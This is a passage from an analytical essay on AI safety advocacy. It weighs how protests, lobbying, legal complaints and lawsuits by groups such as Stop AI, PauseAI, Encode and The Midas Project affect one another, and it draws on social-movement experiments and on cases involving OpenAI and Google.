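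*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments suggesting that disruptive tactics can reduce support for a movement. Participants saw accounts of different protests and were less willing to support a movement when its protests were more extreme, for instance when activists blocked traffic or damaged property. Chaining a door is the same kind of tactic, though milder than much of what the experiments tested. Stop AI also had worse publicity in December 2025, when a member disappeared after police had warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI.

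Extreme protesters may still help their moderate allies. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this with 2,772 people in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022). When some groups in a movement used radical tactics, people supported its moderate groups more, apparently because they looked more reasonable by comparison. If the same is true of AI safety advocacy, Stop AI could make Encode's lobbying more acceptable. But the participants were members of the public reading short descriptions. An attorney general negotiating with OpenAI has months of evidence and professional advice, and is less likely to judge one group by comparing it with another.

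### How the tactics depend on each other

The clearest link is between legislation and complaints. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a safety statute because Encode and others had lobbied for one. Illinois' auditors may also help future complainants by checking safeguards that outsiders can't see, but only if outsiders learn what they find.

Complaints can also help legislation by exposing gaps in a law. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex drew attention to how easily a company can rewrite its framework, a gap that only legislators can close.

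PauseAI and The Midas Project used almost the same method, comparing a company's published promise with what it did. PauseAI got an informative answer from Google despite having no law to invoke, while The Midas Project got a denial from OpenAI. One possible reason is that an admission under SB 53 could expose OpenAI to a penalty, so its lawyers would be careful about what it conceded. Google could reveal the timing of AISI's tests without legal risk. PauseAI also had the support of about 60 parliamentarians.

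Protest could also make officials pay more attention to letters. In Britain, PauseAI followed a demonstration within two months with a parliamentary letter making the same demands, so the demonstration may have helped recruit signatories. The American cases show no sign of such a connection. The hunger strikes took place in September 2025, during the last weeks of OpenAI's negotiations with the states, but they targeted Anthropic and DeepMind. Bonta's summary of his lawsuit mentions no protest.

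The tactics can also interfere with each other. OpenAI, for example, used Musk's lawsuit to ask Encode about its work on SB 53. A group that both lobbies and goes to court has to assume that its opponents may use the court case to request what it wrote while lobbying.

### Selection effects

The legal route looks better than it is because advocates chose it for a case that suited it. They wrote to Bonta and Jennings about OpenAI because OpenAI was a charity and the two officials already had power over it. The hunger strikers could not have used that route, since neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind is controlled by a charity that an American attorney general supervises. A letter to Bonta under charity law about either company would probably have achieved as little as Reichstadter's letter to Amodei.

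People who want a total ban are also more likely to protest, because no existing law would let an official grant one. The nonprofits' lawsuit of November 2026 is an exception, since it asks a court for something close to what Stop AI wants. If the lawsuit fails, the protesters' poor results may be due more to the size of their demand than to their choice of tactic.

The incomplete record makes letters and complaints in particular look more successful than they are. A blockade or a vetoed bill fails publicly, but a complaint that an agency ignores may never become known. The known legal cases are mostly those that someone thought worth publicising. The clearest result among them came in a case where a charity needed two officials' agreement to raise tens of billions of dollars, a situation that advocates can't create.
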